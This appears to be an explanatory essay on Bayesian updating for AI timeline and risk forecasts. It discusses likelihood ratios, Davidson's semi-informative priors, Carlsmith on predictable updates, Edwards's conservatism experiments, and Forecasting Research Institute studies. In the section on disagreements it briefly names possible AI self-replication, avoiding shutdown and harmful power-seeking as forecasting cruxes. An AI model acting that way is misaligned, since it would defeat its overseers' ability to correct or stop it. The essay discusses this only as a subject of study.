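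The same calculation can show how much better results should have raised a forecast that was in fact lowered. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that, after that year's observations, full automation of AI research within three years looked roughly half as likely. Suppose the author had given results this disappointing a 60% chance at the start of the year. Better results should then have multiplied the probability by 1.75 on average. The multiplier would have been 3 if disappointing results had seemed 80% likely, and 1.125 if they had seemed 20% likely. A forecaster who halves a probability after an unsurprising year, but can't describe any results that would have tripled it, has either lowered it too much or started too high. Economists have built statistical tests for excessive revision on the same principle.

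The balance applies to probabilities but not to median dates. Suppose a forecaster gives the target event a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2040, and will soon learn which is right. The median is 2030 today. It has a 60% chance of staying there and a 40% chance of moving to 2040, so on average it will move four years later, to 2034, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. To check a set of revisions for consistency, forecasters need the probabilities for fixed dates.

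### Early and late milestones

"By the end of 2028" covers both a milestone reached next month and one reached two years from now. The table below divides the forecast more finely, and its first two rows add up to the 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 of the original example.

| When the milestone first occurs | Chance in short, medium and long timelines | Overall chance | Revised probability of a short timeline | Factor |
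|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.01 | 14% | 69% | 3.5 |
| During 2028 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.09 | 22% | 28% | 1.4 |
| In 2029 or 2030 | 0.15, 0.30, 0.20 | 23% | 13% | 0.65 |
| Not by the end of 2030 | 0.05, 0.30, 0.70 | 41% | 2% | 0.12 |

A milestone reached in 2027 multiplies the probability of a short timeline by 3.5, because long timelines almost never include it that early. If the milestone is first reached in 2029 or 2030, it is evidence against a short timeline, since most short timelines would have included it already. The factor of 2.2 in the original example is an average of 3.5 and 1.4, so a forecaster who sees the milestone in 2027 should use 3.5.

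A late milestone can still raise the forecaster's probability of a short timeline. If the milestone has not been reached by the end of 2028, that probability falls to 6%. Reaching it in the next two years raises the probability to 13%, which is about double the 6% but still lower than it was in 2026. (These figures don't account for whether the target event itself has happened by then, which is further evidence.) The factor therefore depends on both the date of the milestone and the date of the forecast it revises.

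### What the passing of time shows

Sometimes the only news is that the target event hasn't happened yet. Forecasters have often handled this with the *rule of succession*, which Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated with the sunrise. Suppose someone has seen the sun rise N days in a row and knows nothing else about the universe. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before any observations, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability that it rises tomorrow is then (N + 1) / (N + 2). By the same rule, an event that has not happened in N trials has a 1 / (N + 2) chance of happening in the next one.

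Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, applied this rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He counted each year without AGI since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth launched the field, as one failed trial, for a total of 64 by the end of 2020. The rule gave a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

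Davidson rejected the 20% because the rule starts with a 50% chance of success on the first trial. Someone using it in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. Davidson's later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, notes that the rule would also have given a 50% chance of nuclear war in 1950, right after a second country acquired the bomb. When the starting probability is far too high, decades of failure lower it but still leave it too high.

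The answer also depends on the length of a trial. With trials of two years, the chance of AGI in the first decade falls from 91% to 83%, and with trials of a month it rises to 99%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, proposed a formula that avoids this choice. If an event hasn't happened in T years of observation, the chance that it won't happen in the next t years is

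1 / (1 + t/T)

After 64 years without AGI, the formula also gives a 20% chance of AGI in the next 16. Such a forecast changes slowly as time passes. After another ten years without AGI, the chance for the following 16 years would be 18%. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula, like Laplace's rule, overestimates the chance of events that have had little time to happen.

Davidson's solution was to choose the first-trial probability instead of accepting 50%. If it is 1/M, then after n failures the chance for the next trial is

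1 / (M + n/v)

where v is the number of "virtual successes", a setting that controls how readily the forecaster learns from failure. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explanation of the method by a forecasting research group, shows its effect. Starting from 1/100, a hundred failures reduce the chance to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson mostly used 1. The other two inputs are the date on which to start counting and the definition of a trial.

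For the first-trial probability he looked at comparable efforts, including 11 ambitious technologies and scientific advances that took a median of 75 years to complete. He settled on 1/300 for a year of research, with a plausible range of 1/1000 to 1/100, and called all the supporting arguments fairly weak. With 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. He then tried two other definitions of a trial:

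| What counts as one trial | Central estimate of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% |
| A 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers | 8% |
| A 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system | 15% |

The estimates rise because research effort and computing power were growing fast, so each calendar year contained more trials. Davidson assumed, for instance, that total researcher-years had been growing by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general. He gave each definition a weight of 30%, assigned the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

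A commenter on the copy of Epoch AI's explanation on the forum LessWrong called the method useless because AGI research had no clear "first trial" whose probability anyone could sensibly estimate. Davidson's report partly answers this. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to a 50% chance that AGI takes no more than 299 trials. People can judge whether that is plausible without believing that research is a series of separate attempts. The first-trial probability is still a guess, though, and it affects the result more than any other input.

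The method's most useful lesson is that a long failure should count heavily only against a forecast that gave early success a high probability. Sixty-four years without AGI multiply the yearly chance of AGI by 0.82 if the first-trial probability was 1/300, by 0.61 if it was 1/100, and by 0.03 if it was Laplace's 1/2. Davidson concluded that the lack of AGI by 2020 was not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. He added that anyone who put the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

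Davidson's replies to readers of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* point out that when a forecaster allows some chance that AGI is impossible, a lower initial probability of success can lead to a higher forecast. Suppose the forecaster began in 1956 with 20% on "impossible" and 80% on Laplace's rule, which gives early success a high probability. By 2020, "impossible" has more than 90% of the weight, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is below 2%. If the forecaster instead starts with a first-trial probability of 1/100, "impossible" rises only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%. The second forecast is higher because 64 years of failure shift less weight to "impossible" when early success was already considered unlikely.

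In the same replies, Davidson estimated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2028, his 8% probability of AGI by 2036 would fall to about 4%. Nearly all of this drop comes from having half as much time left before the deadline, rather than from learning from eight years without AGI. In the calendar-year version, the probability drops from 4.2% to 2.1%, and it would still drop to 2.2% if the forecaster learned nothing from those years.

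A reader of Davidson's later post objected that a constant chance per trial ignores technical progress. Davidson's report had tested models in which AGI requires several steps in sequence, so the hazard rate starts close to zero and rises. After a few decades, the yearly chances of AGI in these models were within a factor of two of those in his simpler models. The results were similar because the models contained no information about how many steps remained. A forecaster who has that information can reasonably expect the hazard rate to rise during years when nothing arrives.

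Davidson's 2021 estimate of 8% by 2036 was a starting point for someone who knew how much effort had gone into AI but, by design, nothing about what AI systems could do. Forecasters who used that evidence already gave much higher probabilities. The AI Futures Project records that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2029 in early 2022 and 2027 by the end of that year. To move from 8% to 50% by 2036, a forecaster needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 11.5. Two milestones as informative as the one in the opening example, each with a ratio of 3.2, would give a combined ratio of about 10 if they were independent evidence.

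### When a forecaster can expect to become more worried

After each new AI model comes out, many people become more worried about AI, including some who had expected a model about that good. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed this in himself and in 2023 asked whether it could be rational. He was writing about the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI systems that pursue goals people didn't intend, but the mathematics is the same for timelines.

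Carlsmith argued that the direction of a revision can be predictable even though the possible revisions, weighted by their probabilities, must average to zero. In his example, someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, at the time a hypothetical future model, will be frighteningly capable. They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate today should be 42%. That estimate has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32, which average to zero.

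People should never give more than a 1/x chance to their probability rising by a factor of x. This restates the 1/q limit in terms of the size of the rise, and it covers all future evidence, not only a single milestone. Someone who now puts the target event at 5% by 2030 should give at most a one in ten chance to their estimate ever reaching 50%.

Carlsmith thought that people should usually expect evidence to move them towards what they already believe, since they expect it to favour the truth. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, gives an example with two equally probable models. On average, the data raise a model's probability to 0.60 if it is true and lower it to 0.40 if it is false. In the opening example, the average later probability of a short timeline is 37% if the timeline really is short and 16% if it isn't. The forecaster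 thinks it probably isn't, so they should expect to become more doubtful, and there is a 64% chance that their probability will drop to 6%. If forecasters who doubt short timelines keep moving their dates earlier year after year, either they have met a series of real surprises or they have reacted too little each time.

There are exceptions, and Carlsmith credits the AI researcher Katja Grace with a good one. A passenger on a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles down the river, and knows that if there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One in ten waterfalls is deadly, so the chance of dying is 8%. There is an 80% chance that the passenger will see no sign, and the chance of dying will then rise to 10%. The passenger can expect to become more worried about something that will probably not happen. Likewise, people who think advanced AI is likely to arrive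 and slightly likely to be disastrous can expect their worry to grow as its arrival becomes more certain, and then to fall if all goes well.

The exception holds only if the passenger can't hear how big the waterfall is before reaching it. If clues about the danger arrive early, they should on average reassure someone who believes the danger is small. The predictable increase is also modest, multiplying the risk by 1.25 (1/0.8). The missing sign alone can't justify a passenger's jump to 50%.

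Carlsmith applied the test to himself. In 2021 he published estimates of a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. Together these implied a risk of only about 8% in a world that had such AI. When he imagined facing those systems, he expected to be more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. By the rule, he should have thought in 2021 that such an increase was less than 50% likely.

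He did not want people to use such rules to defend an old estimate. Forecasters should correct a wrong estimate, even if that estimate made such a large correction look almost impossible. This limits the test's usefulness, because a forecaster who overreacts to news can also claim to be correcting an earlier mistake. That claim is harder to make if the forecaster wrote down in advance what each outcome would imply.

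### News that bears on only one route

A milestone is often evidence about only one way of reaching advanced AI. In that case, applying a single factor to the whole early part of the forecast gives the wrong answer.

Forecasters on LessWrong discussed this problem in connection with an argument that a trillion times more computing power (twelve orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) would probably be enough for transformative AI. Anyone persuaded by the argument has to lower their probability that thirteen or more orders of magnitude are needed. The simplest method is to delete that part of the distribution and scale up the rest in proportion. The argument's author recommended roughly this method.

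One commenter objected with a game of two coins. A player scores 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the player scores 2 if the second coin is heads and 3 if it is tails. The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are 50%, 25% and 25%. Someone then reveals that the second coin is heads, which rules out a score of 3. Scaling up the other two chances in proportion would give 67% for 1 and 33% for 2. The correct answer is 50% each, because the second coin contains no information about the first, so all the probability from 3 should go to 2.

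In the commenter's AI version, there is a 20% chance that some unproven approach delivers transformative AI with at most five orders of magnitude more compute. Learning that a different, more compute-intensive approach would work with at most twelve orders of magnitude rules out most of the slowest futures. It doesn't make the unproven approach more likely to work, so the 20% should stay almost exactly the same, whereas proportional scaling would raise it to about 26%.

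The argument's proponent accepted the logic but doubted that it applied here. If twelve orders of magnitude are probably enough, then eleven are nearly as likely to be enough, and ten nearly as likely as eleven. The proponent thought that someone 80% confident in twelve should be at least 50% confident in nine and perhaps 25% confident in six. On this view, the argument also affects the early part of the distribution, because the same route could succeed sooner. The commenter conceded that the early part should rise somewhat, but less than proportionally, because it rested mostly on unexpected combinations of techniques that the argument didn't address. They never settled the size of the increase, which depends on how much of a person's early probability comes from current methods working better than expected and how much from something new.

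Forecasters can split the early timeline by route before applying Bayes' theorem. Suppose a forecaster puts 20% on advanced AI arriving by 2031 through current methods, 10% on it arriving by then through a new idea, and 70% on it arriving later or never. The milestone is a result that current methods would produce if they were on course. It has an 80% chance of occurring in the first case, a one-in-three chance in the second, and a 20% chance in the third. The chance in the second case is the same as the milestone's overall probability across all three cases.

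| Outcome | Probability today | If the milestone occurs | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2031, through current methods | 20% | 48% | 6% |
| By 2031, through a new idea | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Later or never | 70% | 42% | 84% |

If the milestone occurs, the chance of arrival by 2031 rises from 30% to 58%. A forecaster who applied the current-methods factor of 2.4 to the whole 30% would wrongly get 72%. Missing the milestone cuts the probability for current methods by more than two thirds, but the total only falls to 16%. Even a complete failure of current methods should not push the total below 10% unless it is also evidence against the new idea.

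## Asking forecasters how far an event would move them

Someone has to judge how probable a milestone is in each timeline. Researchers can ask forecasters for either a likelihood ratio or a conditional forecast of the target event.

A perfectly consistent person would give matching answers. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of a short timeline and a likelihood ratio of 3.2 imply a conditional forecast of 44%. Experiments from the 1960s suggest that many people would give a lower number. An answer of 30%, for instance, implies a likelihood ratio of only 1.7.

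### Judging one piece of evidence at a time

Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, wanted to help military warning centres draw conclusions from many weak pieces of evidence. *Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968) describes his method, in which people estimate a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence and a computer combines the estimates using Bayes' theorem.

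The largest test appears in Edwards's *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (1966). Thirty-four students played the staff of a warning centre in an imaginary 1975. They had spent about ten hours learning an invented history of the world and scored well in an exam on it. Each student worked through 18 scenarios of 60 reports each, from radar, spies and satellites. In one report, agents estimated that Soviet paratroop units had grown by about 20% in eight months. After every report, the students judged each of five possible wars against continued peace, starting from odds of 5 to 1 in favour of peace.

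Edwards had planned to ask for the probability of each report under each hypothesis. Six of the experimenters tried this themselves and couldn't do it, because the answers depended on irrelevant details. For example, a cake decorated with candied flowers is more likely to appear at a diplomatic reception than one decorated with candied edelweiss, whether or not war is coming. The detail changes both probabilities in the same proportion, so it cancels out of their ratio. Descriptions of AI milestones are full of such details, which is a good reason to ask forecasters for the ratio directly.

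One group of students estimated likelihood ratios. The other three groups combined the evidence in their heads and reported the result as odds, as a probability, or as a fair price for insurance against each war. Edwards meant the insurance group to represent how commanders normally work.

| What the students reported | Who combined the evidence | Final odds of war when the computer's were 99 to 1 | Change in final odds when the computer's changed 100-fold |
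|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratios | Computer | 99 to 1 | 100-fold |
| Odds | Student | 4 to 1 | 7-fold |
| Probabilities | Student | 4.6 to 1 | 6-fold |
| Insurance prices | Student | 1.9 to 1 | 3.5-fold |

Edwards calculated the odds in the third column from lines fitted to the results, and the last column follows from the slopes of those lines. The groups largely agreed about which way the evidence pointed, but the students who combined it themselves changed their estimates much less. Edwards used the term *conservatism* for this tendency to revise opinions in the right direction but not far enough.

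He had also seen it in tasks with a known correct answer, such as a poker-chip task like Zlotnick's. After drawing 25 more blue chips than red, people gave the mostly blue bag a probability of only 80% to 90%, when the correct figure was above 99.99%. *Conservatism in complex probabilistic inference* (Phillips, Hays and Edwards, 1966) used a simulated radar display that showed people how likely each signal was under each hypothesis. When the correct probability was 95%, people typically answered between 50% and 75%. Since the display supplied the likelihoods, the error must have come from combining them.

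The computer's answers may also have been wrong. The wars were invented, so Edwards had no true outcomes to compare them with. In a smaller experiment that did have correct answers, multiplying people's likelihood ratios worked far better than asking for their overall odds, but the results were sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough. Multiplying the ratios was reasonable in Edwards's study because he had chosen reports that had little to do with one another, but AI milestones are seldom so unrelated. The CIA's 1969 trial showed that the method does not always produce a more extreme forecast.

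A follow-up with eleven of the students tested whether people should see the running total while they estimate. Those who could see it gave weaker ratios. Their final odds changed only about 20-fold when those of the group without the display changed 100-fold. Edwards thought they were partly adjusting their ratios to get the total they wanted. A timeline forecaster could avoid this by writing down the likelihood ratio for a milestone before working out how far it moves the median date.

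### Building a tree of events

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts useful to policymakers, asks forecasters for conditional forecasts. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. It focused on the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. Its factors can't be used directly in a timeline forecast, because they don't apply to the date when advanced AI arrives. The same procedure would work for a question such as "Will the target event happen by 2035?"

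A *conditional tree* is a diagram of events that lead towards a final outcome. Each link shows the factor by which one event multiplies the probability of what follows. In the institute's made-up medical example, learning that someone is vaccinated halves their chance of infection, and then learning that they have been exposed multiplies it by 3.5, so together the two facts multiply the original chance by 1.75.

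The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records in short-term forecasting. Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer first asked for the person's probability of extinction. The interviewer then asked for events that were at least 10% likely by some date, often 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. The person chose the best one, gave a revised probability assuming it happened, and repeated the exercise for later dates. Staff then wrote 75 questions precise enough to settle with a yes or no.

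The interviews had two weaknesses that anyone copying the method should avoid. People tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events instead of duller, more likely ones. The interviewers also didn't ask how probable each event was, and later wished they had. Without that probability, nobody can tell whether an event with a large factor is worth watching.

### Value of information

An event deserves attention if learning whether it happens is likely to change the forecast substantially. The *value of information* measures this by averaging the size of the revision over both possible answers. With U for the target event and c for the milestone, the institute's formula is

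VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

where D measures how far a new probability p is from an old probability q:

D(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the probability doesn't change and grows with the size of the revision. The most valuable information a forecaster could get is the answer to the target question. Dividing the milestone's value by the value of that answer gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that learning the milestone's outcome would remove on average.

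The table applies the formula to a forecaster who gives the target event a 20% chance of happening by some date. The first milestone comes from the earlier example with short, medium and long timelines.

| Milestone | Chance it occurs | Forecast if it occurs | Forecast if it does not | Factor if it occurs | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly likely and relevant | 36% | 44% | 6% | 2.2 | 21% |
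| Dramatic but very unlikely | 0.5% | 90% | 19.6% | 4.5 | 1.2% |
| Dramatic and unlikely | 5% | 90% | 16% | 4.5 | 12% |
| Likely but barely relevant | 50% | 22% | 18% | 1.1 | 0.25% |

The second milestone has twice the factor of the first but is only about one eighteenth as valuable, because it will almost certainly not occur and forecasters would learn almost nothing from its absence. Raising its chance to 5% makes it ten times as valuable, even though the factor stays the same.

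An unlikely event can still be worth tracking when the target event is even less likely. One superforecaster in the study put extinction at 0.1%, gave a certain event a 0.5% chance, and would have raised the extinction estimate to 10% if it occurred. Half of the estimated risk therefore came from cases where the event occurred, and learning whether it happened would have removed 25% of the forecaster's uncertainty. Timeline forecasts for the next few decades rarely involve such small probabilities, so milestones with a chance well below 1% are seldom worth tracking for those forecasts.

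### Were the new questions better?

Eight superforecasters first gave snap judgments on all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers used these judgments, and rankings from colleagues who knew the experts' views well, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. They rated 13 of the new questions this way, along with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

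Nine of the 13 new questions scored higher than every popular question. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in forty). Among questions about 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = .10).

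The new 2030 questions were nine times as informative as the popular ones, but on average they would still remove only 1.2% of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction. The comparison also favoured the new questions, because most had passed a screening in which the same eight people took part. The researchers chose the others mainly for popularity, and users of forecasting sites don't pick questions for what they reveal about extinction. Some low-scoring questions might score quite differently if the target were an arrival date instead of extinction. The popular question about language models playing chess scored 0.00%, but someone forecasting AI progress might learn something from the answer.

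### What an average factor hides

The highest-scoring 2030 question asked about AI systems depriving many people of basic freedoms, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. Experts gave extinction an average probability of 17%, and their forecasts implied that this event would raise it by an average factor of 1.9. McCaslin and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get the experts' probability of extinction if the event happens, about 32%.

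This summary is convenient, but it doesn't describe the view of any actual group. Eleven experts took part in the survey, and each answered only some of the questions. The 17% is an average over the whole group, while the 1.9 comes from five people. The factor also couldn't apply to everyone, since it would raise any starting probability above 53% to more than 100%.

The superforecasters' average factor for the same event was 13.4, and almost all of it came from the person who would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 10%, a factor of 100. The other seven had an average factor of about 1. Three of them wouldn't have changed their estimate at all, and one would have lowered it. The median, which isn't affected by how extreme the highest answer is, was close to 1.

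A forecaster who gave the event the group's average chance of 16% also could not consistently have the average factor of 13.4, because that chance limits the factor to 1/0.16, or about 6. Each person's own answers could satisfy this limit, because the one with the huge factor thought the event extremely unlikely. Averaging the chances and the factors separately ignores which chance went with which factor.

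Averaging probabilities would have given a milder result. If the other seven had left their estimates unchanged, the group's average probability of extinction would have risen from 0.25% to about 1.5%, a factor of six. Without the same person's answer, this question's score would fall from 3.6% to about 0.5%, and the advantage of the new 2030 questions in the headline comparison would shrink from nine times to about six.

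McCaslin and colleagues defend using the mean by arguing that one unusual answer in a small sample may represent a real group in the wider population, but that is a reason to show the group separately. Anyone collecting factors for a timeline forecast should publish each person's starting probability, the chance they give the milestone, and their forecasts if it is reached and if it isn't. Readers can then see whether "a factor of 2" means that everyone would double their estimate, or that most would leave theirs unchanged and one person would raise theirs sharply.

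### People who would be moved by different events

It can be unclear even whether an event should raise or lower a forecast. When the Forecasting Research Institute summarized the trees study online, a reader asked why experts thought a public warning of AI danger would make extinction more likely, when it might frighten governments into acting. The researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. They added that in another study, a largely overlapping group had expected warnings that involved many deaths or great damage to reduce the risk.

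That other study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant spent 31. They read, argued and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. The median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 25% to 20% in the worried group and from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Many participants said their views had changed for reasons other than the arguments.

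The two groups would respond to different news. The worried group's best questions concerned whether researchers could make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Both groups would learn something from whether METR or a similar organisation found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. If no evaluator had found this by 2030, the worried group would be less worried, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing.

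One of the best questions due by 2030 would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair. The researchers point out that this is not very surprising, because if one question could be expected to settle most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which dominate public discussion, were weak cruxes, but they could still be useful evidence about timelines. Both the worried group and the sceptics gave a probability of around 90% that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, so they mostly disagreed about what would follow. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. A capability milestone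 could therefore greatly change someone's forecast of when AI will outperform humans but hardly affect their forecast of when it will replace humans as the main force shaping the future.

### A condition that had already been met

Progress overtook a conditional forecast in the institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters about the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several specified abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

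The factor is therefore 5, and it multiplies a yearly probability. If the 0.3% was an overall forecast for 2028, it already included some chance that models would have these abilities by then. With a factor of 5, a consistent forecaster could have put that chance at 20% at most.

By the time the study came out, models had met the virology condition. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, did about as well on the test as the best team of virologists, years earlier than most participants had expected. The experts' 1.5% risk estimate assumed several abilities, and o3's result established only one of them, so that figure can't be taken as their current estimate. Forecasters who learned that the test was easier for AI than expected might also decide that it was a poorer guide to danger. Researchers who ask how far a milestone would move a forecast should first check whether it has been reached,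 and ask again if it has.

Later evidence moved forecasts the other way. In 2025, a company called Active Site ran a randomized trial of whether access to language models helps people with practical laboratory work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results. They also predicted that the risk would double if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful. They expected the risk to rise much less than the success rate, presumably because laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs.

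### How far to trust the answers

People's judgments about what would move them can be very unstable. Two months after their snap judgments, the superforecasters in the trees study gave considered answers to mostly the same questions. For the questions due by 2030, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.03, so the first set was almost useless for predicting the second. All the superforecasters who answered the question about AI revenue at first gave it a value of zero, but it ranked second in the main survey. The person with the hundredfold factor rated the same event at 1.8% of the maximum value the first time and 25% the second, though the wording of the question had not changed.

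The correlation of 0.99 for the questions about 2050 to 2070 is less reassuring than it looks, because one person gave one question an extremely high score both times. The correlations for most of the other questions were between 0.1 and 0.4. These results cast doubt on the minute-long judgments the researchers used for screening more than on the 20-minute ones behind the published scores. Nobody has repeated the longer exercise to see whether its answers are stable.

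The samples were also too small to rank the events. Among the superforecasters, none of the differences between individual questions were statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons. Many participants struggled to be consistent. At first they often gave a higher chance to the event and extinction both happening than to extinction happening at all. The survey software detected these errors and prompted participants for new answers, which made the numbers consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

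Thinking about a milestone can also change the starting forecast. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay by a forecaster who worked on these methods, describes someone who starts with a 10% chance of the target event, then considers a related event and finds that their conditional forecasts imply 13%. For instance, they might give the related event a 30% chance, and the target event a 24% chance if the related event happens and 8% if it doesn't. The related event then multiplies the forecast by 2.4 if measured from the original 10%, but only by about 1.9 if measured from the corrected 13%. The second figure is right because the rise from 10% to 13% came from thinking harder and doesn't depend on whether the related event happens. The essay's formula is designed to count such inconsistencies as a sign that the related event is informative,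 so it mixes the effect of thinking harder with the effect of the event. Thinking harder may also have changed the starting forecasts in the trees study, where two superforecasters had roughly quadrupled theirs by the time of a later survey about combinations of events.

Nobody has yet done the most important check, which is whether people who say an event would double their estimate actually double it when the event happens. Some may find the event less alarming than they expected, and others may react more strongly to a real event than to a description of one. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking participants again once the 2030 questions have answers, and comparing their new probabilities with the ones they predicted. Even a perfect match would show only that people can predict their own revisions, not that the revisions made their forecasts more accurate. For extinction by 2100, nobody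 can determine whether accuracy improved in time for the answer to be useful.

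## How the wording of a milestone changes what it shows

Forecasters usually have an ability in mind when they define a milestone, but they can only check whether the milestone's written description has come true. The result is a false positive if the description comes true without the ability, and a false negative if the ability arrives but the description remains untrue.

In the earlier example with three timelines, the short timeline had a probability of 20%. The milestone had an 80% chance of occurring in the short timeline, 40% in the medium one and 10% in the long one. Suppose these last three figures are the chances that the ability itself appears, and that the wording causes errors equally often in every timeline. The likelihood ratios below compare the short timeline with the other two combined.

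| Wording | Ratio if it comes true | Short timeline then | Ratio if it does not | Short timeline then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 3.2 | 44% | 0.27 | 6% |
| Comes true in 30% of cases without the ability | 1.8 | 31% | 0.27 | 6% |
| Stays untrue in 30% of cases with the ability | 3.2 | 44% | 0.53 | 12% |
| Both errors | 1.6 | 28% | 0.63 | 14% |

If a milestone is defined too loosely, an AI system can reach it without having the ability it is meant to test. Reaching it is then weaker evidence of the ability, though failing to reach it still shows that the ability is missing. An overly strict definition has the opposite effect, because a system can have the ability and still fall short. Failure then reveals less, while success still shows that the system has the ability.

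### Whether the 2024 olympiad silver counted

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the conditions differed from the contest's in two ways. People translated the problems into formal mathematical language by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

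Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, announced the result to users of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether a system that needed three days for a problem could claim a silver medal. Another participant raised a more serious doubt: three of the solved problems required contestants to find an answer before proving it, and the people who translated the problems into Lean might have supplied those answers. The translators had not done so, and Buzzard said that if they had, he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds".

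The translation is a minor detail if the forecaster wanted to know whether AI can find difficult proofs, but if the question was whether AI can take on an unfamiliar task unaided, counting the silver would be a false positive. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* dismissed the extra time because engineers can usually speed up a system once it can solve a problem at all. Its greater concern was that AlphaProof, one of the systems, had solved the hardest problem by a long, tedious analysis of cases, a method that, according to the article, would rarely work on interesting mathematics.

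Some forecasters settled such questions beforehand. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, a prediction market on the 2025 contest, required human time limits but accepted problems in either formal or ordinary language. Those rules would have allowed the translation but not the three days. The dispute made no difference to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, because he had written in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) that a silver or bronze would not change his forecasts.

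Strict rules can make a milestone count as missed even when AI has the ability it was meant to test. The IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge, required developers to release their system openly before the contest. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and restated his forecast to depend on whether the technical ability existed. A prediction market tied its contract on an AI gold in 2025 to that challenge and one other prize. AI systems reached gold-medal scores that July, and OpenAI's worked from the official problem statements within the human time limits, according to Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Yet in the last trades listed by Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, traders paid 99.9 cents on the dollar for "No".

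### The share of code written by AI

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He didn't specify whose code, or what counted as code.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked the forecast about seven months later, reading it as a claim about Anthropic alone. It estimated that AI had written about half of the lines that staff merged into shared code. The share was probably closer to 90% if the count included all useful code, such as single-use scripts. Amodei called the forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams but not uniformly.

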